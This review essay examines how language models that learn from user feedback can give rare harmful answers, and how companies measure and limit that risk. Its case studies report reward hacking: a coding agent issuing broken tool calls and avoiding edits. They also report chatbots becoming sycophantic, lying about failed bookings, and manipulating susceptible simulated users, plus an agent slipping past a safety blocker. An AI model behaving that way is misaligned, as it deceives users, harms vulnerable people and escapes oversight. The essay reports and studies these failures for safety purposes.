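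Unless trainers prevent it, training tends to remove the variety in sampled answers that it learns from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy, a measure of how widely it spread its probability over the next token, fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps as it stopped exploring. Trainers can raise the temperature to compensate, but a fixed temperature applies equally where alternatives help and where they only cause errors. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) recommends exploring mainly near the start of an answer, where the model is usually less certain. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026), a model learned to set its own temperature, with higher values for harder problems and at turning points in the reasoning, and lower values during calculation.

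### What learning adds to ordinary use

Users already receive some rare answers from models that aren't learning. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any wording meant to get around their safeguards. For each request, they took one greedy answer, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, and then 10,000 samples at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

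| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers. With 10,000 tries per request, even rare mistakes by the judge can inflate the results. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made this mistake less often, at least on that model's answers.

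The exposure that exploration adds is the difference between the harm rate with it and the rate that users would have faced otherwise, multiplied by the number of answers:

$$N\,(q_{\text{exploring}} - q_{\text{ordinary}})$$

If a company already samples at temperature 1 and starts collecting verdicts on those answers, this difference is zero at first, and learning may then reduce the harm. If the company would otherwise have given greedy answers, nearly all the harm from sampling is additional. That additional harm can also persist, because training narrows the model's answers and the company has to keep reintroducing variety if it wants the model to keep learning.

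Learning adds another risk when verdicts are wrong. If a user or an automatic checker mistakenly approves a harmful answer, the model becomes more likely to give that answer, so more people receive it and it has more chances of being approved again. If the model weren't learning, the mistaken approval would not affect later users.

### Measuring probabilities this small

To limit this exposure, an operator would need to know $q$, and estimating it by plain sampling takes more than $1/q$ answers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods that take less computation on three transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed in random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Python code and Spanish text, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens with true probabilities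 between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they measured with about 4 billion runs for each model and source. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

The best methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then used importance weights to correct for sampling those inputs more often than they would normally occur. A second approach extrapolated from the model's internal activations without finding any such input. It did worse than the search methods but better than plain sampling. The exercise was easier than the real task in some ways, because the outputs were single tokens, only the inputs were random, and the researchers adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an operator wouldn't have.

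*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined the estimates on the same benchmark without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no suitable input and returned zero, which is the most dangerous error if the token stands for a catastrophe. The main extrapolation method tended to overestimate. The paper's own method treats a one-in-a-million event as a series of more common steps, such as six one-in-ten steps, and estimates each in turn. It was less biased, but its errors varied widely between tokens.

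Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied the same idea to whole responses from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts came from an artificial distribution of tokens, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

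To estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed request, Angell and colleagues altered its internal activations to create an unsafe version, sampled from that version, and used importance weights to calculate the original's rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for similar accuracy, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. The method requires access to the model's weights. It can also fail if the unsafe version rarely gives some kinds of harmful answer that the original does give, because the importance weights then become very large (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

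Forecasting from a small test is harder still. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each of 100 to 1,000 queries was to produce a specific harmful text, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, and extended it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

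The same researchers also predicted the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to cause harm. When they used 1,000 test queries to predict it for up to 500,000 queries in use, their predictions were off by a factor of about 20 on average. All the forecasts assumed that users would ask the same kinds of question as the testers.

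*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of how often new OpenAI models would misbehave after release. The researchers took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, had a new model write the next reply, and compared its rate of misbehaviour with the rate in real use. Across about 1.3 million conversations, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on using the browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations but occurred at 35.2. The researchers add that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million (the chance of missing it is 90%).

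Such forecasts apply to a model that samples in its usual way. An operator who raised the temperature would need new forecasts, because the probabilities of the rarest answers change most.

### The safe-exploration problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) calls the general problem safe exploration. A learning agent must sometimes take actions that don't look best given what it knows, to find out what they do, but it may not understand the consequences. A bad action loses some points in a video game, but it can crash a robot helicopter or leave an agent in a situation from which it cannot recover.

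Epsilon-greedy explores by picking actions at random, regardless of danger. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) makes the same objection and adds that curiosity does not make an agent safe. An agent that seeks novelty in a game learns to avoid dying only because restarting the level returns it to what it has already seen. Amodei and colleagues warned that more sophisticated exploration could be worse than random actions, because consistently following a bad plan may do more damage than making isolated mistakes.

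Amodei and colleagues nevertheless thought that agents could often predict danger from very little knowledge. For example, a person needs to know very little about tigers to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. Designers can also forbid particular disasters, for example by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but this works only if they can list the possible disasters in advance. Amodei and colleagues thought designers were unlikely to manage this for an agent that runs a power grid. They also outlined several ways to limit the danger, including simulation and human checks.

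A later theoretical paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), shows that guaranteeing optimal long-run behavior in any environment can make exploration dangerous. The agent has to keep testing actions that look bad, in case it is wrong about them. If actions that can destroy it remain available indefinitely, it eventually either tries one or loses the ability to act. The paper concludes that researchers need to decide more precisely what safe exploration should achieve.

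A language model can be useful without such a strong guarantee, and it has already learned about dangers from text. Pretraining and safety training make most dangerous answers unlikely before anyone uses the model, which is a large advantage over an agent that starts with no knowledge. But Angell and colleagues' repeated sampling shows that this knowledge doesn't eliminate the danger, and the model acts on it less reliably at a higher temperature.

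## What happened when deployed models learned from users

Several companies have trained deployed models on their users' feedback, and some of those models got worse. Such a failure supports the argument about rare answers if a user received a harmful answer to which the model had assigned a low probability. But the feedback may instead have rewarded the wrong thing, or an update based on one situation may have changed the model's behavior in others where the change was inappropriate. Supervised learning can fail in these last two ways as well, so they aren't evidence about the danger of sampling rare answers.

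### Random choices on a news page

Companies were testing random choices on their users long before chatbots. In 2016, researchers at Microsoft described the Decision Service, which chose what to show people, such as the articles on the MSN home page. It made some choices at random, counted a click as a "yes" and logged the probability of every choice so that importance weights could later correct for the randomness. Editors had already selected the articles, so a random choice might bore a reader but was unlikely to cause greater harm.

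Companies mostly remained this cautious with later systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that they restrict the learner to a narrow part of a larger system, train it on logs with recorded probabilities, and test new versions on a small share of traffic first. Meta trains its bidding system conservatively on past data because mistakes in live auctions are costly. The survey also finds few genuine cases of production use, since many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on old data.

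### Code suggestions at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 company post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how they trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

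In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent whenever the chance is below 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

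Cursor uses the score-function estimator, which needs answers from the current model. The company therefore releases a new version to users, collects their decisions and takes the next training step, all within 1.5 to 2 hours. If requests arrive at a steady rate, there are 25 to 33 million per update, though only some of them lead to a suggestion.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones. For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they assigned users to the two models at random.

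They also don't give a sampling temperature or say how often users saw unlikely suggestions. They report no harm from such suggestions. Serious harm would be surprising, because a suggestion changes nothing until the programmer accepts it.

A more likely problem is that the model gets no feedback when it shows nothing. If it wrongly learns that programmers dislike some kind of suggestion, it stops showing that kind and gets no evidence to the contrary. The acceptance rate can't reveal the mistake, because it covers only suggestions that users saw. Rejections can also be ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source reconstruction of the system, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends eleven seconds reading a long suggestion is therefore recorded as rejecting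 it.

### A coding agent with a new version every five hours

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands, so its mistakes can do more damage than a bad suggestion. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from live use, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release.

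In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also came 10.3% faster. These gains are fairly small, and the post doesn't include margins of error or sampling settings.

It does describe two ways in which the model exploited its rewards. At first, the trainers discarded every example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. A discarded example acts like a reward of 0, so if the model's real attempts at a hard task mostly earn negative rewards, the broken call gains some of the probability they lose. Cursor wants this effect in Tab, where showing nothing also earns 0, but in Composer the trainers had to start counting broken calls as failures.

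Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. The trainers noticed this while monitoring and changed the reward.

Both failures came from the rewards. Composer's broken calls may well have been rare at first. A single one does a user little harm, so they became a problem only once training made them common.

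Jackson and colleagues argue that users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible when an agent stops editing code, because any programmer would notice. It is less convincing when users enjoy the fault.

### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and do so about once in 1,000 answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted an answer with a heart as a "yes" and any other answer as a "no", although most users who gave no heart probably just didn't react. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot.

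Because there were so few hearts, the researchers first trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by sampling four answers to each question and using this reward model, along with separate ones for helpfulness and safety, to choose among them. Users therefore never saw the answers the model learned from. They used only the finished models, in a test that randomly assigned each user to one of three models and covered at least a million prompts per model.

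| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts per million answers | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger gain in hearts is clear, but the smaller one is doubtful. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 19%, and even that may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may send many.

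Training on hearts had the side effect of making models say goodbye at the wrong time. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. One of the trained models answered a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day and ending the conversation. The model with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's messages were unclear. People like a farewell at the end of a conversation, but the update also made farewells more likely at the beginning, where they make no sense.

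The goodbyes probably account for few of the extra hearts. Per million answers, the most heavily trained model produced about 20,800 more answers with "bye" than the baseline and received 280 more hearts. If those extra answers received hearts at twice the normal rate, they would explain only about 21 of the 280. Most of the rest may have come from the model's more cheerful tone.

The reward model had looked reliable before training. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. But nobody had trained those versions to raise that score, so the test couldn't show how well it would predict hearts once a language model was trained to raise it. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because people rarely send a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward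 to counter this, but the safety score still fell somewhat in both trained models. Those losses come from what a heart measures, and would occur even if the chatbot never gave an unlikely answer.

### Thumbs at OpenAI

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

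The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this reward, along with changes to memory and other parts of the system, probably weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not separate the effects of the changes, so it is unknown how much the thumbs data contributed. A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

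Some of this sycophancy may also predate any feedback training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, but also cites a failure to find it in OpenAI's models at that stage.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each after new training and a round of checks, whereas Cursor updated its model every few hours. For this update, the checks included a live comparison with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it because the users' response was positive.

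A live comparison can catch a bad update only if it measures something that the update makes worse. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they'll probably reward it during the test too, and a larger test would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good.

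The company's explanation suggests that the verdicts rewarded the wrong thing. It doesn't mention exploration, and the flattery was widespread enough that the company recognised the problem within two days.

### Manipulation of simulated users

Before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested in simulation how harmful such training could become (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's responses from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers sampled 160 conversations per environment, treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on those two groups.

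The model had been through safety training, and at first it rarely behaved badly except in some conversations where users asked for advice about a risky action. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and theft, telling customers that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Ordinary random sampling was enough to produce these behaviours. Rare answers therefore played a part at the start, but the rewards made them common. If the ratings had been sound, a harmful answer would have received a thumbs-down and become rarer.

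In a setting that resembled therapy, the researchers made only some users susceptible, meaning that those users would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage the habit in those users while giving the rest proper advice. This gets more reward than treating everyone alike, because it wins the approval of the 2% without losing anyone else's.

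The model could use almost any clue to recognise susceptible users. In one test, half the users were susceptible, and only their favourite colour distinguished them from the others. In another, both groups sent identical opening messages, so the model had to tell them apart later in the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

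Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the trained models. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Discarding conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot began to talk customers out of booking at all, which is harder to detect.

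The simulation made manipulation easier to learn in several ways. The researchers told the model playing a susceptible user what to reward, such as support for a decision to overspend. The booking tool always failed, and the chatbot's instructions included a note that users couldn't see error messages. Every simulated conversation also received a rating, whereas Meta's chatbot got one heart per 1,000 answers. The experiments show what training can do with bad verdicts, but can't show how many real people would give them.

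Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimise some form of user feedback. They think this training could have contributed to the behaviour, but they had no access to the companies' models or logs, so the cause of those harms remains unknown.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) has since measured how models influenced the beliefs and behaviour of real participants in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. It did not test whether training on users' feedback teaches a model to manipulate them.

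### Personal agents and shopping assistants

*Sleep-Time Training* (2026) describes the models underlying personal agents as frozen during use, although these agents would seem well suited to this kind of learning because they work for the same person repeatedly. Many products adapt through memory instead. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code keeps notes on their preferences and feedback. A mistaken note in one person's memory doesn't affect everyone the way a mistaken update to a shared model can.

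Training an agent on one person's verdicts is also hard because each task usually happens only once. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test with 3,800 office and research tasks. The agent gets one live attempt at each task, and a simulated user assesses it once. The agent faces what they call an "exploration bottleneck", because a real user would have moved on before it could try a different approach.

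Shopping assistants have a simpler signal, which is whether the customer buys something. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses logs of real conversations to train an assistant to give a higher rank to the product the customer bought. It also extracts preferences from the customer's next message, which may explain what was wrong with the previous answer.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) goes further, proposing a series of live comparisons in which each one tests a version of the model and collects the data to train the next. To keep the answers varied enough to learn from, it suggests having the model pick characteristics such as tone, emoji use and length at random. This deliberately explores on users, but it is much less dangerous than raising the probability of every unlikely answer, because it mostly varies how the model says something.

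### No reported harm from exploratory answers

None of these accounts traces a harm to an unlikely answer sampled for learning. The causes that Cursor, Meta and OpenAI identified were faulty rewards or lessons applied too widely. In each case, the behaviour had become common enough to show up in monitoring or ordinary use. A single harmful answer to one user would be much harder to notice.

The absence of such reports is only weak evidence that exploration is safe, because these systems seem to have done little risky exploration. Meta compared candidate answers before any user saw them, and Microsoft's service chose from articles that editors had approved. Cursor trained on answers from everyday use, but it didn't report the sampling temperature. Neither did Meta or OpenAI, so outsiders can't calculate how often these companies' users received low-probability answers.

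Comparison groups don't provide the missing evidence. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a careful two-week test on the shopping platform Taobao, which randomly assigned users to either a new system, retrained weekly, or the existing one, with 5% of traffic in each group. But Taobao measured clicks and sales, just as Meta counted hearts. Even if someone had checked all million answers in one of Meta's groups and found no serious harm, this would rule out only rates of harm above about three in a million.

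An operator could trace a harm to exploration only by logging how likely the answer was with and without exploration, and then finding out what happened to the person who received it. Microsoft's service recorded the probability of each choice, but companies can seldom learn what a user did next from a click, a heart or a thumbs-up. Companies also choose what to publish, and they have little reason to write about a bad answer that only one user saw.

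## Ways to learn without giving users risky answers

A company that wants verdicts on unlikely answers can collect them away from its users or reuse verdicts it already has. It can also limit how much the deployed model differs from a safe one, have people check answers before users see them, or ask an expert for the right answer when the model is unsure.

### Judging answers in a test environment

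Trainers can let the model answer in a test environment, collect the verdicts there and release only the finished model. No user receives the test answers, so trainers can sample at temperature 2 or force the model to try options to which it assigns almost no probability. If a program checks the answers to mathematics problems, it gives the same verdicts in the test environment as in real use, so this protection does not reduce sample efficiency.

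Other verdicts, such as whether an explanation was clear or a complaint was settled, depend on the user. In these cases, trainers often have a language model play the user. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulated users ranging from cooperative customers to vague or emotional ones with lasting personalities.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared such simulations with real people. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in a 165-task test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also rated the agents too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were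 too high by 18% of the rating scale. On an index of realism from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

A model trained on yes/no feedback from simulated users gets a "yes" for answers that would annoy real customers, and its trainers may not notice. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the most common failure of simulated users has almost no effect on the agent's reward. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that most work on training assistants with simulated users still relies on role-playing language models, although they are poor substitutes for people.

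A learned rater has a similar weakness, because training can over-optimise its scores, as it did in Ye and Benton's experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) counters this by periodically running real trials of highly rated proposals and adding the results to the rater's records. But if a real trial means giving the answer to a user, that user may still get a risky answer.

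### Learning from recorded answers

A company can also train a new model on answers that an older model has already given users, using importance weights to correct for the difference in how often the two models give each answer. If the older model gave an answer once in 10,000 times and the new model would give it half the time, the answer's weight is 0.5/0.0001, or 5,000.

Suppose also that this answer is always right and that the log contains 10,000 judged answers to the same question. The answer should then contribute 0.5 to the new model's estimated pass rate, and each time it appears in the log, it adds 5,000/10,000 = 0.5.

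| Appearances in the log | Chance | Estimated contribution to the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 18% | 1 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.5 or more |

The estimate is right on average, but it is exactly right for only 37% of logs and implies a pass rate above 100% for 8% of them.

*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) limits this noise by clipping, which replaces every weight above a maximum $M$ with $M$. If $M$ is 100, each appearance adds 0.01. The standard deviation and the average of the estimate both fall from 0.5 to 0.01, which creates a bias of 0.49 that more data would not correct. With a million logged answers, the unclipped estimate would usually be within 0.1 of the true value of 0.5, while the clipped one would still average 0.01.

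The direction of the bias matters for safety. With rewards of 1 and 0, clipping makes unfamiliar good answers look worse than they are, which keeps the new model close to the old one. But if the log records harm as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, clipping makes this answer look 50 times less harmful than it is, and an answer that never appears in the log looks perfectly safe. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore shift the losses so that the worst possible outcome counts as 0 and anything better counts as a gain, which means answers missing from the log are treated as the worst possible. A similar shift fixed the image classifier that learned from logged verdicts.

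Their method, POEM, also penalises a candidate model if the log gives only a noisy estimate of its performance. They tested it on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. An older system, trained on 5% of the data, guessed the labels of each item four times, and the only feedback POEM received was the number of wrong labels in each guess. POEM improved on the older system by between 39% and 55% as much as training on the full labels did. When the researchers made an older system almost deterministic, POEM just reproduced that system's most probable answers.

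Swaminathan and Joachims also point out that if the older model never gave some answers, it is easy to construct cases where the learner never finds the best answers, however large the log.

Logs from language models often lack the probabilities that importance weights require. For this reason, *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trains a model on users' logged conversations without an exact correction. When the probabilities are available, trainers can check them by averaging the weights, which should average one over a large enough sample. *Advantage Matching* (2026) measures weights for whole answers during training and finds that their average deviates from one. It attributes this to a mismatch between the model being trained and the one that produced the answers.

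Training on a log doesn't show users any new answers, but releasing the trained model does. In the example, a single "yes" could lead a company to release a model that gives half its users an answer that used to be rare.

### Conservative exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study a company that wants to experiment on its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue. Let $\mu_0$ be the average reward of the company's default choice, $m_s$ the average reward of its choice in round $s$, and $\alpha$ the fraction it can afford to lose. After every round $t$, the company must satisfy

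$$m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_t \;\ge\; t\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0$$

The Conservative UCB algorithm treats the difference between the two sides as a budget. If the default earns 0.5 on average and $\alpha$ is 10%, each round with the default adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested option might earn nothing, so trying it could use up 0.45. The company must therefore use the default nine times before it can try an untested option once. As the algorithm learns more about an option, its lower estimate of that option's reward rises and further trials use up less of the budget.

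This caution sacrifices fairly little reward. With $K$ alternatives and $n$ rounds, an ordinary bandit algorithm loses about $\sqrt{nK}$ in total reward compared with always making the best choice, ignoring constants and logarithms. The constraint adds about $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$. For four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, these losses are 200 and 80. If the company can accept losing only 1%, the second figure rises to 800. Wu and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithms, no algorithm can avoid this extra loss in the worst case.

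The constraint applies to total reward, so it does not rule out an individual catastrophe. After 1,000 rounds with the default, the budget is 50, which is enough to cover 111 choices that earn nothing, and any of these could be a catastrophe. An option that earns 0.6 on average but does serious harm once in 10,000 times may not even use up the budget, because it still looks better than the default. The company could give catastrophes a reward of −1,000,000, but then an untested option might lose a million, and it would take 20 million rounds with the default to build up enough budget for one trial.

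Later versions of the constraint also allow individual bad answers. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards received instead of their expected values, but still constrains only their running total. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, 2026) adapts it to people choosing the better of two options, as they often do when training language models. It constrains only the better option shown, so the worse one can be arbitrarily bad. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) guarantees, with high probability, that every version of the model tried during training meets the safety constraints. This is stronger than a limit on the running total, but it applies to each version as a whole, not to every answer.

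A more direct way to control rare answers is to limit how much their probabilities can grow. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe model $\pi_0$ and a newly trained model $\pi$, and release a mixture of the two:

$$\pi_\beta(a) \propto \min\big(\pi(a),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a)\big)$$

Suppose the safe model gives an answer once in 10,000 times, the new model gives it half the time, and $\beta$ is 10. The cap reduces the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.001. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one then roughly doubles it, to one in 500. The answer's importance weight is about 20 instead of 5,000, so we can use the safe model's log to predict the released model's behavior much more accurately.

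To choose $\beta$, the method starts with a cap so tight that the released model matches the safe one, then loosens it step by step. At each step it estimates the new harm rate from the log and adds an allowance in case the next answer is as bad as possible. It stops before the total exceeds the user's tolerance. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm then stays within this tolerance, plus a small term that depends on how much one logged example can change the cap.

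In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the problem. The cap kept that rate at the chosen level, and sometimes improved the best results because fewer trials were wasted. But those improvements came with tolerances above 60%, far above what a company would accept for serious harm. A tolerance of one in a million would require about a million logged answers just to allow for the next answer, even if none of the logged answers was harmful. The guarantee also assumes that users keep asking the same kinds of question and, as Prinster and colleagues stress, holds only on average across questions.

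### Review before an action takes effect

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train game-playing agents without a single catastrophe. A person watched the agent, blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect, and substituted safe ones. The person also gave the agent a penalty each time, so it got negative feedback without doing any damage. After about four and a half hours, a classifier called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over.

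The researchers chose catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment:

- In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The Blocker prevented every attempt.
- In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. The Blocker prevented every attempt here too.
- In Road Runner, it must not die on the first level. Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but never stopped.

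Blocking did not seem to slow learning. Agents that received large penalties but were not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what the penalties had taught it. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3, since it needed new mistakes to relearn to avoid the action. A deployed model that suppresses a harmful answer after a "no" might forget in the same way.

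The failure in Road Runner was partly due to the reward. An agent that died at the right moment could replay part of the first level, where points were easier to get. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position that the Blocker didn't classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors among the Blocker's 20,000 training examples, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

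They estimate the human time needed as

$$\text{time per observation} \times \frac{\text{observations}}{\text{catastrophes}} \times \text{catastrophes needed}$$

In Pong, review took 0.8 seconds per observation and the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. Review therefore takes longer as the model becomes safer. If a chatbot gave one harmful answer in a million and a reviewer needed ten seconds to read each answer, collecting 120 examples would take 38 years of reading day and night.

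Saunders and colleagues suggest having agents seek out catastrophes early, including in simulation, so that the reviewer sees more of them per hour. For language models, trainers could do this with an altered, unsafe copy of the model, like the one Angell and colleagues used to estimate rare harms.

A reviewer must also be able to act in time. Evans's *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently* gives the example of a truck speeding on a slippery road, where braking at the last moment is too late, and suggests intervening well before an action becomes dangerous. A written answer is easier to stop because a reviewer can read all of it before the user does, but the user has to wait.

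In later work on robots, people often take over the controls instead of only blocking an action. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes some systems that store the person's corrections as demonstrations and others that treat the moment of takeover as a negative reward. In its own system, a learned agent decides when to intervene and what to do, with a person only as a backup. This saves labour but relies on the learned agent to recognise danger, which the Blocker failed to do in Road Runner.

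### Asking for the right answer when unsure

A model can also avoid a risky guess by asking an expert what to do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that weights possible models of the expert by how well they fit the expert's past choices. The learner gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted models assigns to it, and asks the expert with the remaining probability.

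For example, suppose two models are credible:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Ask the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the expert | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Second model of the expert | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Learner | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The learner never gives answer C on its own, because one credible model predicts that the expert wouldn't. If the correct model is among the credible ones, the learner's probability of choosing any given answer on its own is never higher than the expert's. The expert may also choose that answer when asked, so if the learner asks with probability $\theta$, the answer's total probability is at most $1+\theta$ times what it would be if the expert always chose.

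These small increases can compound over many steps, so the learner must ask less often as it learns. A model counts as credible if its weight is at least a fraction $c$ of the combined weight of itself and all the more credible ones. Let $w$ be the starting weight of the correct model and $|A|$ the number of possible answers. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{c^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

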